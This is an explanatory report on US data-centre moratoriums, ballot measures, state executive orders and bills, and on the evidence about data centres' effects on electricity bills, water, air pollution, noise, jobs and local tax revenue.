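| Palm Beach County, Florida | 1 year | Applies only from 50 MW |
| Anne Arundel County, Maryland | 15 months | Chosen over a ban; exempts existing sites |

In nearly every moratorium the Federation of American Scientists reviewed, officials said that their zoning code did not yet deal with data centres and that they needed time to study them. The dispute is often about how long a moratorium should last. In Memphis, an 18-month moratorium failed on a 6–6 council vote, and councillors then passed a 135-day version 7–5 on 20 October (Greenwood, 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*).

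Boise, Idaho, moved much faster, even though nobody had applied to build there. Its mayor proposed a moratorium on "mega data centers" on 6 November, and the council approved it four days later with immediate effect. Acting before an application arrives helps a city because no developer yet has a vested right to argue about. But an early moratorium can be harder to defend, at least in California, where courts want evidence of an immediate threat.

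A city can also undercut a county's moratorium by annexing land. In August 2026, Mercer County, Kentucky, adopted a one-year moratorium while Burgin, a small city in the county, was considering whether to annex land for a data centre. Annexation would remove the land from the county's control and let the project proceed, according to *A Kentucky county passes a data center moratorium* (Sonka, 2026). Burgin residents packed a council meeting to object, and the council delayed its vote. Tucson, by contrast, had refused to annex the Project Blue site.

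### What follows a pause

Local governments often need more time than their first moratoriums allow. Edmond, Oklahoma, voted 5–0 in November to extend its moratorium to 30 June 2027, and Baltimore County, Maryland, extended its own by a year. Marshalltown's council debated permanent rules for more than three hours on 9 November, then sent part of the package back to its planning commission. Lexington, Kentucky, extended its pause to October 2027. Its council also voted unanimously to advance a permanent zoning change that would remove "computer and data processing centers" as a principal use, according to the city's *Data Centers in Lexington*.

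The permanent rules usually allow data centres under tighter conditions. Nine of the 23 zoning ordinances in the Federation of American Scientists sample define a data centre in the local code for the first time. Some, including those of Kansas City and Lawton, Oklahoma, reclassify data centres from commercial to industrial, which often confines them to particular districts. Others require a special permit and a public hearing, or set minimum distances from homes and limits on noise and water. In *Ordinance No. 2026-07* (2026), Spencer County, Indiana, adopted standards specific to data centres after finding that their effects were "distinct from conventional industrial uses".

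Local rules can be strict enough to effectively ban the largest data centres. In July 2025, Oldham County, Kentucky, paused all data centre applications for 150 days after a company proposed a site that WEKU's *Oldham County passes sweeping data center moratorium, executive fired over recording* (2025) described as one of the world's most powerful data centres. The county's governing body approved the pause 4–2 and removed a draft exemption for a pending application, according to Forward Kentucky's *Oldham County passes sweeping data center moratorium*. In November 2026, almost a year after the original 150 days ended, the local site Focal News' *Oldham County Enacts Strict Data Center Rules, Becoming Among First in Kentucky* (2026) reported permanent rules that effectively exclude hyperscale data centres.

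Residents who want a ban may also object to regulations. In Mason, Michigan, opponents gathered 700 signatures for a referendum on the city's new data centre ordinance because they considered it too weak. The petition suspended the ordinance, and the mayor said that waiting for the vote would have left the city unable to act for five months. The council repealed the ordinance 4–2 in March 2026 so it could pass a new one sooner, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*.

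### What voters decided

In April 2026 voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, approved a limit on tax incentives by 2,710 votes to 1,371 (66 per cent). The city must now hold a public vote before it creates a tax incremental district worth more than $10 million. In such a district, a city can use the extra property tax from a development to pay costs connected with it. The measure applies to any large project and does not stop a data centre whose developer does not need this funding.

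In Monterey Park, 86 per cent of voters backed a permanent ban, which faced no formal opposition. The developer, HMC StratCap, had said when it withdrew in March that it would stay out of the campaign, according to Governing. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, said the result signalled that the area was "closed for business".

Ballotpedia, which tracks American elections, found that voters favoured limits in 46 of the 47 local data centre measures they had decided by 4 November 2026. Of those measures, 41 were on the ballot on 3 November. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*, breaks down the results:

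| What voters did on 3 November | Measures |
|---|---|
| Approved a full ban | 5 |
| Approved a partial ban, such as one on large sites only | 12 |
| Approved a six-month moratorium | 3 |
| Approved other binding rules on zoning, public votes or financial guarantees | 5 |
| Approved a non-binding statement of opposition | 2 |
| Defeated a non-binding statement of support | 7 |
| Refused a rezoning, a new permitted use or a set of negotiating terms | 6 |
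| Defeated a proposed review requirement | 1 |

Fewer than half of the 41 votes produced a ban of any kind. Forty went against data centres, but nine of those were advisory. Four of the rezoning votes concerned a single project in Wilmington, Ohio. Ohio had 21 measures and Illinois had seven, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). The Ohio cities of Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centres that use more than 25 MW.

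In Florida, the city of Edgewater adopted a full ban on data centres. Volusia County, where Edgewater is located, had adopted its own ban two weeks earlier, but that ban covers only unincorporated land and so does not apply in the city.

The one exception on 3 November was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected, by 325 votes to 105, a proposal to require an independent technical review and a public hearing for large developments. The vote is hard to interpret as support for data centres. It did not affect the multibillion-dollar data centre that Applied Digital was already building there. The mayor opposed the proposal but disputed that the vote was a simple referendum on data centres, according to Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*.

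The industry won more clearly in Clarksville, Arkansas, on 1 December, when voters let the city issue up to $55 billion in bonds for a data centre already under construction (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). The city had approved the bonds in July, but residents forced a referendum with 425 signatures on each of two petitions. Rejecting the bonds would have removed a source of finance without directly prohibiting the project. Those two measures bring the record for the year to 46 of 49.

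Even so, the places that voted are not a representative sample of the country. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026) reports an earlier Ballotpedia count in which residents' petitions had put 31 of 38 measures on the ballot. A petition needs volunteers and signatures, so it is most likely where opposition is already strong. Residents who welcomed a data centre, or did not notice one, had little reason to seek a vote.

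Many ballot campaigns also fail before polling day. Opponents in Joplin, Missouri, collected about 2,800 of the roughly 5,000 signatures they needed. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that voters could not hold a referendum on the tax incentives for a data centre. Campaigners in Frederick County, Maryland, submitted 21,029 valid signatures, more than the 15,611 required, but the state's highest court blocked the vote because zoning ordinances there are not subject to referendum. Backers of a proposal to ban data centres above 25 MW throughout Ohio missed their target of 413,487 signatures in July and now hope to put it on the ballot in November 2027.

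### What the polls add

Polls avoid this problem because they also reach people who live far from any dispute. In August 2026 the polling firm Embold Research found that 75 per cent of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area, and 61 per cent opposed it strongly. Majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents viewed data centres negatively, according to Prager, in *Trump's Mar-a-Lago neighbors vote for ban that defies the White House*. Opposition is therefore widespread, though less so than the near-unanimous ballot results suggest.

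Support for a pause is also high where data centres are already common. Ohio has more than 200 operating, and 71 per cent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new ones in an October poll by Bowling Green State University that Trapnell cites. But people may feel differently when a particular project comes with tax revenue or construction jobs, as it did in Clarksville.

National politicians are more divided than voters. President Trump has said every American should want a data centre in their town, yet Palm Beach County, where he has a home, adopted its moratorium by a vote of 6–0. The Democrat Sherrod Brown won Ohio's Senate race after calling the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers".

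## What have states done about data centres?

States can influence data centres through permits, taxes and electricity rates. State agencies issue many of the air and water permits that a large site needs. Legislatures decide whether data centres pay sales tax on their equipment, and utility commissions decide which customers pay for new power lines. A state can stop a project by withholding a permit, whereas taxes and rates only change what the project costs. In the summer of 2026, the governors of New York and Texas paused data centre development by executive order.

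### New York's pause

On 14 July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62, which made New York the first state with a moratorium on data centres. By May, developers had asked to connect nearly 12 GW of large projects to the state's grid, including more than 8 GW in 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026).

The order applies to data centres that use, or could use, at least 50 MW. The state's Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC) must set aside applications for discretionary permits to build or expand them. A permit is discretionary if officials use judgement in granting it rather than just checking that the applicant meets fixed requirements. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) lists wetlands, air, water and stormwater permits among those the pause may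 affect.

An application can go ahead if DEC declared it complete before Hochul signed the order. A complete application contains everything DEC needs for its formal review, but DEC may still refuse it. Under the state's environmental review rules, a large project's application is generally incomplete until officials accept a draft impact study or decide that the project doesn't need one. A developer could therefore have spent months preparing an application and still be subject to the pause.

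The order counts facilities on adjoining sites as one data centre, so splitting a campus into smaller buildings would not avoid it, according to Phillips Lytle's *Permitting Paused for Data Centers 50 Megawatts and Above* (2026). The order exempts facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care.

The order also does not cover local permits. A town can still rezone land for a 200 MW data centre and approve the building, and the developer could start work if the project needed no discretionary permit from DEC. Few projects of that size are likely to do without one, because large data centres usually keep many diesel generators for power cuts, and these generally need an air permit.

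The pause lasts until the Department of Public Service, which oversees utilities, finishes a "generic" environmental impact statement. A generic statement covers a type of development across the state, and agencies use it when they review individual projects. The department must hold a public hearing and study energy demand, water, air quality, noise and the effects on disadvantaged communities.

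Hochul set no deadline for the study, so the pause has no fixed end date. She did set deadlines for separate work on connecting large electricity users to the grid. The department must hold a technical conference by 31 December 2026 and publish proposals by 12 February 2027, but meeting those dates will not lift the pause.

The state's economic development agency also had 60 days to write a guide for communities negotiating with developers over issues such as local hiring and infrastructure. It has since published an outline, according to Hodgson Russ' *New York State Issues Data Center Community Investment Framework Policy Outline*. Local governments do not have to use the guide, but it may help a small town that has never dealt with a company the size of Amazon.

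### The bill that Hochul had not signed

On 4 June, almost six weeks before the order, New York's legislature passed a stricter measure, the Responsible Data Center Development Act (S10642 in the Senate). The Senate passed it 44–16 and the Assembly 102–39, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*.

Press reports have confused the two measures. Tom's Hardware's *New York enacts one-year data center ban* reported that Hochul had signed S10642 in July, when she had signed only the executive order. On 2 September the bill was still awaiting her decision, according to Newsday. The bill text published by the New York State Senate differs from the order in several ways:

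| | Executive Order 62 | Bill S10642 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest data centre paused | 50 MW | 20 MW of peak demand |
| What DEC must stop | Processing discretionary permits | Issuing any permit or other approval |
| Main exceptions | Applications complete by 14 July 2026 | Projects already under construction; changes to existing permits and renewals |
| Length | Until the final impact study | One year |
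| Extra subjects in the study | None | Farmland, electronic waste, public health and public subsidies |

Which measure is stricter depends on the project. Only the bill would pause a new 30 MW data centre. The order could hold up a half-built 60 MW centre that still needs an air permit, but the bill would exempt it because construction had begun. If a 60 MW project had a complete application in July but construction had not started, the order would let DEC continue with the application and the bill would not.

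The measures also exempt different users. DLA Piper says both exempt manufacturing, education and medical care, but the Senate's text exempts only research facilities controlled by a public research institution.

The bill's moratorium would end after one year, but DEC would have 18 months to finish the impact report, so permits could resume six months before officials had the findings. The order avoids this by tying the pause to the study, but it gives developers no end date to plan around. Anna Kelles, a member of the State Assembly, welcomed the link to the study but still urged Hochul to sign the bill (Kelles, in *Data Center Moratorium Executive Order Response*). She argued that data centres below 50 MW can also have significant effects.

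If signed, the bill would create permanent obligations that the order does not. A developer of a large data centre would have to hold a public hearing in the host community at least three months before DEC issued a permit. Its notice to residents would have to say how much power and water the site was expected to use and list any tax incentives. Any data centre with a peak load of 5 MW or more would have to get a third of its electricity from renewable sources from 2030, two-thirds from 2035 and 90 per cent from 2040. New large sites would also have to pay for improvements in the host community, such as heat pumps for residents or better drinking-water systems.

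Hochul's deadline to act on the bill depends on when she receives it, a date the legislature and governor often coordinate. Greenberg Traurig says she then has ten days. According to Mintz (2026), she has 30 days if the bill arrives after the legislature adjourns, and it fails if she does nothing. She can also sign on condition that legislators later pass a "chapter amendment", which changes the new law. The bill's Senate sponsor, Kristen Gonzalez, expected such amendments, so the final law might differ from the bill that passed.

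### Can a governor pause permits alone?

Davis Wright Tremaine identifies several unsettled legal questions about Hochul's order, including whether a governor can suspend permit processing and whether the order amounts to a new regulation. An agency would normally have to adopt a new regulation through a formal process with public notice.

In *Rapp v. Carey* (1978), New York's highest court struck down an executive order that made many state employees disclose their finances, because the governor had gone beyond what the legislature had authorised. In *Clark v. Cuomo* (1985), it upheld an executive order that set up a voter registration programme in state offices, because the programme was consistent with a policy already in state law.

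Hochul could argue that her order resembles the second case, since the state's environmental review law already requires agencies to study harm before they approve projects. A developer could reply that state law also sets time limits for handling permit applications, and that a governor cannot suspend those limits indefinitely. The legislature's bill might help either side, since it shows that legislators wanted a pause but thought it should come from a statute and last only a year.

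### Maine's vetoed moratorium

Maine was nearly the first state to act. In April 2026 its legislature passed LD 307, which would have paused data centres of 20 MW or more for 18 months, according to Casper (2026), in *New York Assembly Approves One Year Pause on Large Data Centers*.

Maine Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill because legislators had not exempted a data centre planned for a mill site. She described it as a project "that enjoys strong local support from its host community and region", according to Tom's Hardware. New York's bill would have exempted projects already under construction, but a similar exemption would not have covered the mill project, which was still being planned. The Maine legislature could have exempted that project by itself, but other developers would then have had reason to ask for the same treatment.

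Mills's veto had a firmer legal basis than Hochul's order, because a state constitution expressly gives its governor the power to veto bills. Mills then took a more modest step by executive order, creating an advisory council on data centres on 29 April. The council was due to meet for the first time on 3 June (Maine Department of Energy Resources, *Maine Data Center Advisory Council to Convene on June 3*). She also told state officials to protect other electricity customers from the costs of serving data centres. The Maine Department of Energy Resources (2026) wrote to the state's utility commission on 20 May to ask for its help.

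### Texas: a pause from the state

Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit in August, two months after Hill County repealed its moratorium. Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* dates the accompanying state moratorium to 3 August. In September Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits.

Some permitting continued. The campaign group Public Citizen and FracTracker, which maps energy projects, found 35 permitting actions afterwards. A permitting action can be an approval for a new data centre, but it can also be a renewal or a change to an existing permit. Judging whether the pause is working would require knowing how many of the 35 allowed a developer to build something it could not have built before.

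Abbott's authority over these permits is mostly indirect. A Texas governor appoints the three members of the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality, the state's main environmental regulator, to overlapping six-year terms, and can therefore put strong pressure on them. But state law leaves permit decisions to the commission and its executive director, and a developer whose application stalled could ask a court whether any statute allowed the delay.

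A state pause also gives Texas counties little lasting control, because they will be in the same position as in June if the state resumes permits.

### Freezing tax breaks

More than 30 states have offered data centres tax breaks, most commonly an exemption from sales tax on servers and other equipment. The sums are large because computers make up much of the cost of an AI data centre. Arizona's state sales tax is 5.6 per cent, so on $1 billion of equipment an exemption is worth:

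$1 billion × 0.056 = $56 million

City and county sales taxes can add to that. The saving also recurs, because operators replace their servers every few years.

Arizona has frozen new tax breaks for three years, and Ohio and Illinois have paused new ones too. A freeze on new tax breaks does not affect companies that already have one. Arizona's exemption can last ten years or more, so a company that qualified just before the freeze could keep buying equipment tax-free long after the freeze ends. A freeze mainly hurts developers who have not yet qualified, including any new competitors of the companies that have.

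A state takes little legal risk when it stops offering a tax break. Developers generally have no right to a subsidy that the state has not yet promised them, even if they have a vested right to finish a building. Cancelling an existing tax agreement is riskier because the company could sue for breach of contract.

The main doubt is that a developer that can easily build in a neighbouring state may do so, while one that needs a particular site or power supply may pay the tax. If the developer pays, the state gains revenue but does nothing about noise or water use. Hochul plans to seek changes to New York's own data centre tax incentives in the legislative session that begins in January 2027.

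### Making data centres pay for the grid

To serve a large data centre, a utility may have to build a substation, strengthen its power lines and buy more generating capacity. It usually recovers the money from customers over many years, through rates that the state's utility commission approves. The commission groups customers into classes, such as homes and factories, and divides the utility's costs among them. If all classes share some of the cost of serving a data centre, households help to pay for it.

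The risk is greatest when a project fails. Suppose a utility with 400,000 household customers spends $200 million on equipment for a data centre that never opens. If the households had to cover the whole amount, each would owe $500 before interest.

A cost-responsibility law is meant to make the data centre bear such costs. Oklahoma's HB 2992, which applies to data centres of 75 MW or more, and Tennessee's SB 2128 both take this approach. Oregon adopted a version in 2025 for data centres above 20 MW. It requires regulators to put them in a separate customer class and requires the data centres to sign contracts of at least ten years.

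New York's unsigned bill sets out the method in unusual detail. Each utility would create a separate class for data centres of 20 MW or more and assign to it all the costs of serving them, including new infrastructure and the utility's profit on its investment. The state's utility commission could not approve any change to a utility's rates until the utility had proposed the new class, which gives the bill a strong means of enforcement. Each year, regulators would also calculate how much large data centres had raised the price of power and charge them for the increase. The bill would apply similar rules to water.

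Some of these steps are much easier than others. Regulators can readily assign the cost of a substation to the only customer it serves. It is harder to work out how much of a rise in wholesale power prices is due to data centres, because regulators have to estimate what prices would have been without the data centres, and utilities and developers will probably disagree about the estimate. Whether data centres have already raised household bills is disputed for much the same reason.

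A separate class also doesn't settle who pays if a data centre closes. If one of five data centres in the class closes, the other four could have to cover its share of the costs. If the only one closes, nobody is left in the class to pay. New York's bill would therefore let regulators require financial security, such as insurance or a letter of credit, before a utility serves a large data centre.

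Another safeguard is a minimum bill. In 2025 Ohio's utility commission approved one for new data centres above 25 MW in the area served by the utility AEP Ohio. For up to 12 years, these data centres must pay for at least 85 per cent of the capacity they reserve, even if they use less. A data centre that reserves 100 MW but uses only 50 MW pays for 85 MW. This discourages developers from reserving far more power than they expect to need.

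As in a moratorium, the size threshold determines which data centres the rules cover. Oregon's rules would cover a 60 MW data centre but Oklahoma's would not, although connecting it could still be expensive for a small utility.

States also control only part of an electricity bill, because they can decide how utilities divide wholesale costs among customers but usually cannot set the wholesale price. Tennessee has particular difficulty because most of its electricity comes from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation that sets its own wholesale rates. A state law there mainly affects the local utilities that deliver the power.

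Hochul's executive order is weaker on rates than the bill. It tells the Department of Public Service to consider ways of protecting customers, including a fund that data centres would pay into upfront, but does not require it to adopt any. The department may also consider asking data centres to cut their electricity use when the grid is under strain. Texas's Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, already requires new users of 75 MW or more to be able to reduce their demand in a grid emergency.

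Cost-responsibility laws are more compatible with the industry's growth than a moratorium is. A company that can afford the full cost of its connection can still build, and it can tell residents that they will not pay for it. These laws do very little for opponents who object mainly to noise or the loss of farmland.

### Moratorium bills in other states

In June 2026 fourteen states besides New York were considering pauses, according to a count by the National Conference of State Legislatures that Newsday cited. Legislators in Georgia, Maryland, Oklahoma, Vermont and Virginia had proposed one earlier in the year. None of these proposals had become law by mid-July.

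A proposed amendment to Ohio's constitution would permanently ban data centres above 25 MW, going much further than any of the statewide pauses. Its backers fell short of the required signatures in July and are now aiming for the November 2027 ballot. They also need enough signatures in at least 44 of Ohio's 88 counties, so they cannot rely only on the big cities or the places with the fiercest disputes.

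A constitutional ban would be much harder to undo than a governor's order. Hochul or a successor could withdraw Executive Order 62 in a day. Ohio's legislature could not repeal the amendment by itself, even if smaller or quieter data centres later made the 25 MW limit look badly chosen. Three-fifths of each house would have to vote to propose a change, and voters would then have to approve it.

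## Are the harms that opponents of data centres cite borne out?

The evidence supports some of the complaints much better than others. Data centres have raised electricity costs in the mid-Atlantic and parts of the Midwest since 2025, but before then they may have lowered average rates in much of the country. Their effects on water, air and noise depend mostly on the site and its equipment. Outside metropolitan areas they bring few lasting jobs, though they can pay a county a lot of tax.

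### How a data centre can raise or lower other people's bills

A utility's fixed costs, such as power lines and substations, stay about the same however much electricity it sells. A large new customer can lower everyone's rates by sharing those costs. But it can also force the utility to build more, and its extra demand can raise the price of electricity for existing customers, because the most expensive power plant needed in a given hour sets the wholesale price for all the plants running.

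Suppose a small utility sells 1 million MWh a year, and a data centre arrives that uses another 500,000 MWh (about 57 MW around the clock). These invented figures show what happens if all customers pay the same rate:

| | Before | Data centre arrives, spare capacity | Data centre arrives, supply is tight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing fixed costs | $60 million | $60 million | $60 million |
| New equipment, per year | None | $10 million | $40 million |
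| Wholesale price per MWh | $40 | $40 | $55 |
| Total wholesale cost | $40 million | $60 million | $82.5 million |
| Total cost | $100 million | $130 million | $182.5 million |
| Average rate per kWh | 10 cents | 8.7 cents | 12.2 cents |

A home that uses 10,000 kWh a year saves about $133 in the first case and pays about $217 more in the second.

The result also depends on how regulators divide the costs. Suppose supply is tight and they charge the data centre for all $40 million of new equipment. If the data centre also pays a third of the old fixed costs, in line with its share of sales, everyone else pays 9.5 cents, which is less than before. If it pays none of the old fixed costs, everyone else pays 11.5 cents, because they still pay the higher wholesale price.

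### Bills up to 2024

Much of the country seems to have had spare capacity until recently. In *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States* (2025), Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory compared 48 states between 2019 and 2024. A 10 per cent increase in a state's electricity use was associated with a 0.6 cent per kWh fall in its average price, after inflation. They explain that utilities were spending heavily on replacing old equipment, and states where electricity use grew could spread that cost over more sales.

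The comparison covers all new demand, of which data centres are only a part. The effect was smaller, and no longer statistically significant, for residential prices alone, so households may have gained little from the growth in demand.

*Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) estimates that data centres lowered residential electricity rates by about 6 per cent for the average customer between 2019 and 2024. Developers may choose states where power is cheap, which would make data centres look as if they caused low prices. To avoid this problem, the researchers predicted each state's data centre growth from the length of interstate highway planned there in 1947. This works only if the highway plan affects electricity prices only through data centres, once population and economic output are taken into account, which is difficult to verify. Two of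 the three researchers work for the Electric Power Research Institute, which gets much of its funding from utilities.

Studies of smaller areas found the opposite. Scalera, Bosetti and Pecci (2026), in *Large-Load Electricity Customers and Spillovers on Household Prices*, compared utility territories during the AI boom and estimated that a single hyperscale data centre raises local electricity prices by 4 per cent, with households affected more than businesses. Daniel Yue and Yiyang Zeng found a rise of about 5 per cent in the places where they could measure it cleanly, according to Georgia Tech's *Data Centers Are Booming. Who Benefits?*. For California, *Don't Blame the Data Centers* estimates that connecting the first data centre at a point on the grid raises local congestion costs by $2.30 per MWh (0.23 cents per kWh) in the first year.

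These results are hard to reconcile completely. A statewide average can hide an increase in one utility's territory. Comparing states can also miss a rise in wholesale prices that crosses state borders, because bills rise in both states. Watten and colleagues tested for effects from neighbouring states and found no statistically significant ones, but they describe that test as weak.

Wholesale and retail prices can also move in different directions. In *Processing Power*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas working paper, Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026) estimate that data centres raised wholesale prices by 2 to 6 per cent on average between 2021 and 2025. A household's bill could still be lower if the data centres covered enough of the grid's fixed costs.

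### Why bills rose in the mid-Atlantic

The strongest evidence of harm comes from PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, from New Jersey to Illinois, and in Washington, DC. Besides electricity, utilities there must buy "capacity", a commitment from power plant owners to be available when demand peaks. PJM sets the price by auction, using demand forecasts. Customers across the region pay for this capacity, including those who live far from any data centre.

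Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026), by the independent body that oversees PJM's markets, attributes $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion cost of the latest auction to data centres. Over the last four auctions, it attributes $29.4 billion to them, or 46 per cent of all capacity charges. Much of this pays for capacity to serve data centres that do not exist yet. According to the trade publication Utility Dive, these accounted for $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion data centre cost in the December 2025 auction. If developers cancel those projects, customers will have paid for capacity that nobody needed.

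The higher capacity charges began in June 2025, so studies that end in 2024 don't cover them. In the first half of 2026, wholesale power in PJM cost $114.50 per MWh, compared with $76.16 a year earlier. Monitoring Analytics calculates that it would have cost about $11 per MWh less without the data centres' effect on capacity charges. If a utility passed that $11 on evenly, the average American home would pay about $120 more a year.

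The monitor does not attribute most of the overall increase to data centres. Energy charges rose by more than $23 per MWh, with a sharp spike in January. The monitor's estimate leaves out any effect of data centres on energy or transmission prices, as Utility Dive (2026) notes, so the full effect of data centres may be larger than $11.

The industry's main reply is that data centres cover the cost of serving them. Beer, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates*, reviewed 11 studies for the Data Center Coalition and found no evidence that other customers had subsidised data centres in the past. In four utility territories, each Amazon data centre paid on average $3.4 million more than it cost to serve. The coalition funded the review and saw it before publication.

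Even if that is right, it only partly answers the complaint, because a data centre can pay the full cost of its own connection and power and still raise the market price that its neighbours pay. Beer and colleagues themselves attribute about half of one large jump in PJM's capacity price to growing demand, mainly from data centres, and the other half to changes such as new market rules and power plant closures.

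Prices would probably have risen less if new power plants had been able to connect to the grid faster. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for New Jersey's utility regulator, says PJM expects peak demand to grow from 156 GW in 2026 to 183 GW in 2030, largely because of data centres. It also says that obstacles outside the market are delaying new supply.

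### What more building could do to bills

Forecasts of electricity prices vary mainly because nobody knows how many announced data centres will open. Kay and colleagues estimate that wholesale prices could rise 20 per cent by 2028 if building is moderate, and 50 per cent if developers build what they have proposed and run the centres at high utilisation.

Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, modelled 371 announced projects in Texas, which together would draw 38.9 GW by 2030. With 2023 weather, modelled household costs between May and October rose by 1.64 cents per kWh, or about $16 a month for a home using 1,000 kWh. Higher wholesale prices caused 68 per cent of the increase, and transmission charges caused the rest. Cost-responsibility laws that charge data centres only for their own lines would therefore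 not address most of the increase.

In the model, with only a quarter of the announced data-centre demand, the wholesale part of the increase was still 60 per cent as large. Location also mattered a lot, because some sites were easy to supply while others needed new transmission or local power plants. With gas plants allowed beside the data centres, the total increase fell to 0.92 cents, but neighbours would then live next to a power plant.

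### Water: small nationally, sometimes large locally

Data centres use very little of the country's water. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2024 that they directly consumed about 17 billion gallons in 2023, or 47 million gallons a day. That is equivalent to about 0.1 per cent of the 39 billion gallons a day that public water systems withdrew in 2015, according to the US Geological Survey.

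But data centres can use a large share of a town's water. In The Dalles, Oregon, Google's data centres used 355 million gallons in 2021, or just under 1 million gallons a day. That was more than a quarter of the city's total, according to records the city released after a legal dispute with *The Oregonian*. Scott cites an estimate that a hyperscale data centre uses 5 million gallons a day, as much as a town of 10,000 to 50,000 people, but the figure for The Dalles suggests that many large sites need far less. She also cites research that a fifth of American data centres are in watersheds under moderate to high stress from drought and other causes.

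*Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) found that withdrawals by public water systems rose and stayed higher in counties where data centres grew. The increase may include water for new residents and businesses as well as for cooling.

Evaporative cooling uses the most water on hot days, when homes and farms also need more. An annual average can therefore make a project look easier to supply than it is. The industry has responded with closed-loop cooling, which recirculates the same water. Microsoft announced a design in 2024 that evaporates no water for cooling and, by its own estimate, saves each data centre more than 33 million gallons a year.

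The term "closed-loop" can mislead, however, because the sealed loop may still pass its heat to a cooling tower that evaporates other water. Officials need to know how the heat leaves the building and how much water the site will use on its day of highest demand.

Cooling without evaporation also tends to need more electricity, and many power plants use water. The laboratory estimated that generating electricity for data centres consumed about 211 billion gallons in 2023, 12 times as much as the data centres consumed directly. A design that saves water in a dry county may increase water use at a power station elsewhere, although wind and solar farms use hardly any.

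### Air pollution: the turbines in Memphis

Most data centres burn fuel on site only when they test their backup diesel generators or lose power. Northern Virginia has more of these generators than anywhere else, yet a 2024 study by the state legislature's audit commission found that they produced no more than about 4 per cent of the region's nitrogen oxide pollution. The risk of air pollution is greater where a company generates its own electricity every day.

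Elon Musk's company xAI installed gas turbines in Memphis, Tennessee, to power a data centre without waiting for a full grid connection. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed the project, counted 35 turbines in aerial images in spring 2025. That July, the county health department issued a permit for 15. Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which can irritate the lungs and help form smog. Residents nearby already faced unusually high cancer risks, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026). A community group began its own air monitoring, and the civil rights organisation NAACP sued the company.

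Air quality measurements have produced mixed results. In June 2025 the city commissioned tests on two days and reported no dangerous levels of the ten pollutants it checked. The law centre objected that the tests left out ozone, the main ingredient of smog. *Time* magazine reported that University of Tennessee researchers, using satellite data, found that peak nitrogen dioxide levels immediately around the site had risen by 79 per cent since xAI arrived.

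Both findings could be correct. Pollution can rise sharply and still stay below the official danger level, and two days of testing can miss the worst days. A refinery and a gas power plant near the Memphis site also make it harder to isolate the turbines' share of the pollution. The satellite result is a good reason for continuous ground-level monitoring, but it does not establish how much illness the turbines have caused. xAI said it would fit emission controls to the turbines covered by its permit.

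### Noise: why a legal hum can still be a nuisance

Data centre fans and chillers run day and night. Local noise limits usually use A-weighted decibels (dBA), a scale that gives less weight to low-pitched sound because human ears are less sensitive to it. A 100-hertz hum at 65 decibels counts as about 46 dBA. A data centre could therefore meet a 50 dBA limit while its neighbours hear a constant drone.

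The Virginia audit commission concluded that data centre noise is generally too quiet to damage hearing but that some people living nearby find it seriously disruptive. Operators can reduce the noise with quieter fans and sound barriers, which are easier to design in than to add later. Relatively few people live close enough to be affected, so a county-wide average would be a poor measure of how badly the noise affects them.

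### Jobs: many builders, few permanent staff

Data centres supported about 78,000 jobs in Virginia in 2023, according to an industry group's estimate that Scott cites. Only 17,900 of these were in operating data centres. Another 36,700 were in construction, and the rest were indirect. A typical project employs about 1,500 construction workers, but rural data centres often have fewer than 100 permanent staff. Kansas offers a sales-tax exemption to data centres that invest at least $250 million and create at least 20 jobs.

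Construction work can last for many years in Northern Virginia, where builders move from one data centre to the next. A county with a single campus is likely to lose most of its construction jobs when the campus is finished.

The wider economic benefits depend heavily on location. Yue and Zeng found that after a data centre opened in a county, employment rose by about 3.5 per cent and household income by about 2 per cent. But non-metropolitan counties had no measurable growth in jobs or businesses, although their unemployment rates fell slightly. According to Georgia Tech, rural counties often lack the specialist suppliers and workers a data centre needs, so much of the spending goes elsewhere.

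Alvarez and colleagues also found gains in employment, businesses and wages, along with higher house prices, which benefit owners but may hurt renters and first-time buyers. The data cover only 1995 to 2020, before companies began building the largest AI campuses. Nobody can yet know the long-term effect of a gigawatt site on a rural economy.

### Tax: a county can gain while its state loses

Loudoun County, Virginia, is the industry's best example of local benefit. Data centres there generated $733 million in tax revenue in the 2023 fiscal year, according to a figure from the governor that Scott cites. That is roughly $1,700 for each of the county's residents, who number about 440,000.

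Other counties may not collect as much tax revenue. Few places have as many data centres as Loudoun, and Virginia lets local governments tax computer equipment as well as land and buildings. Ohio and New York generally do not tax business equipment, so a similar data centre there may bring in much less. Equipment also loses value quickly, so revenue can fall if a company stops replacing its servers.

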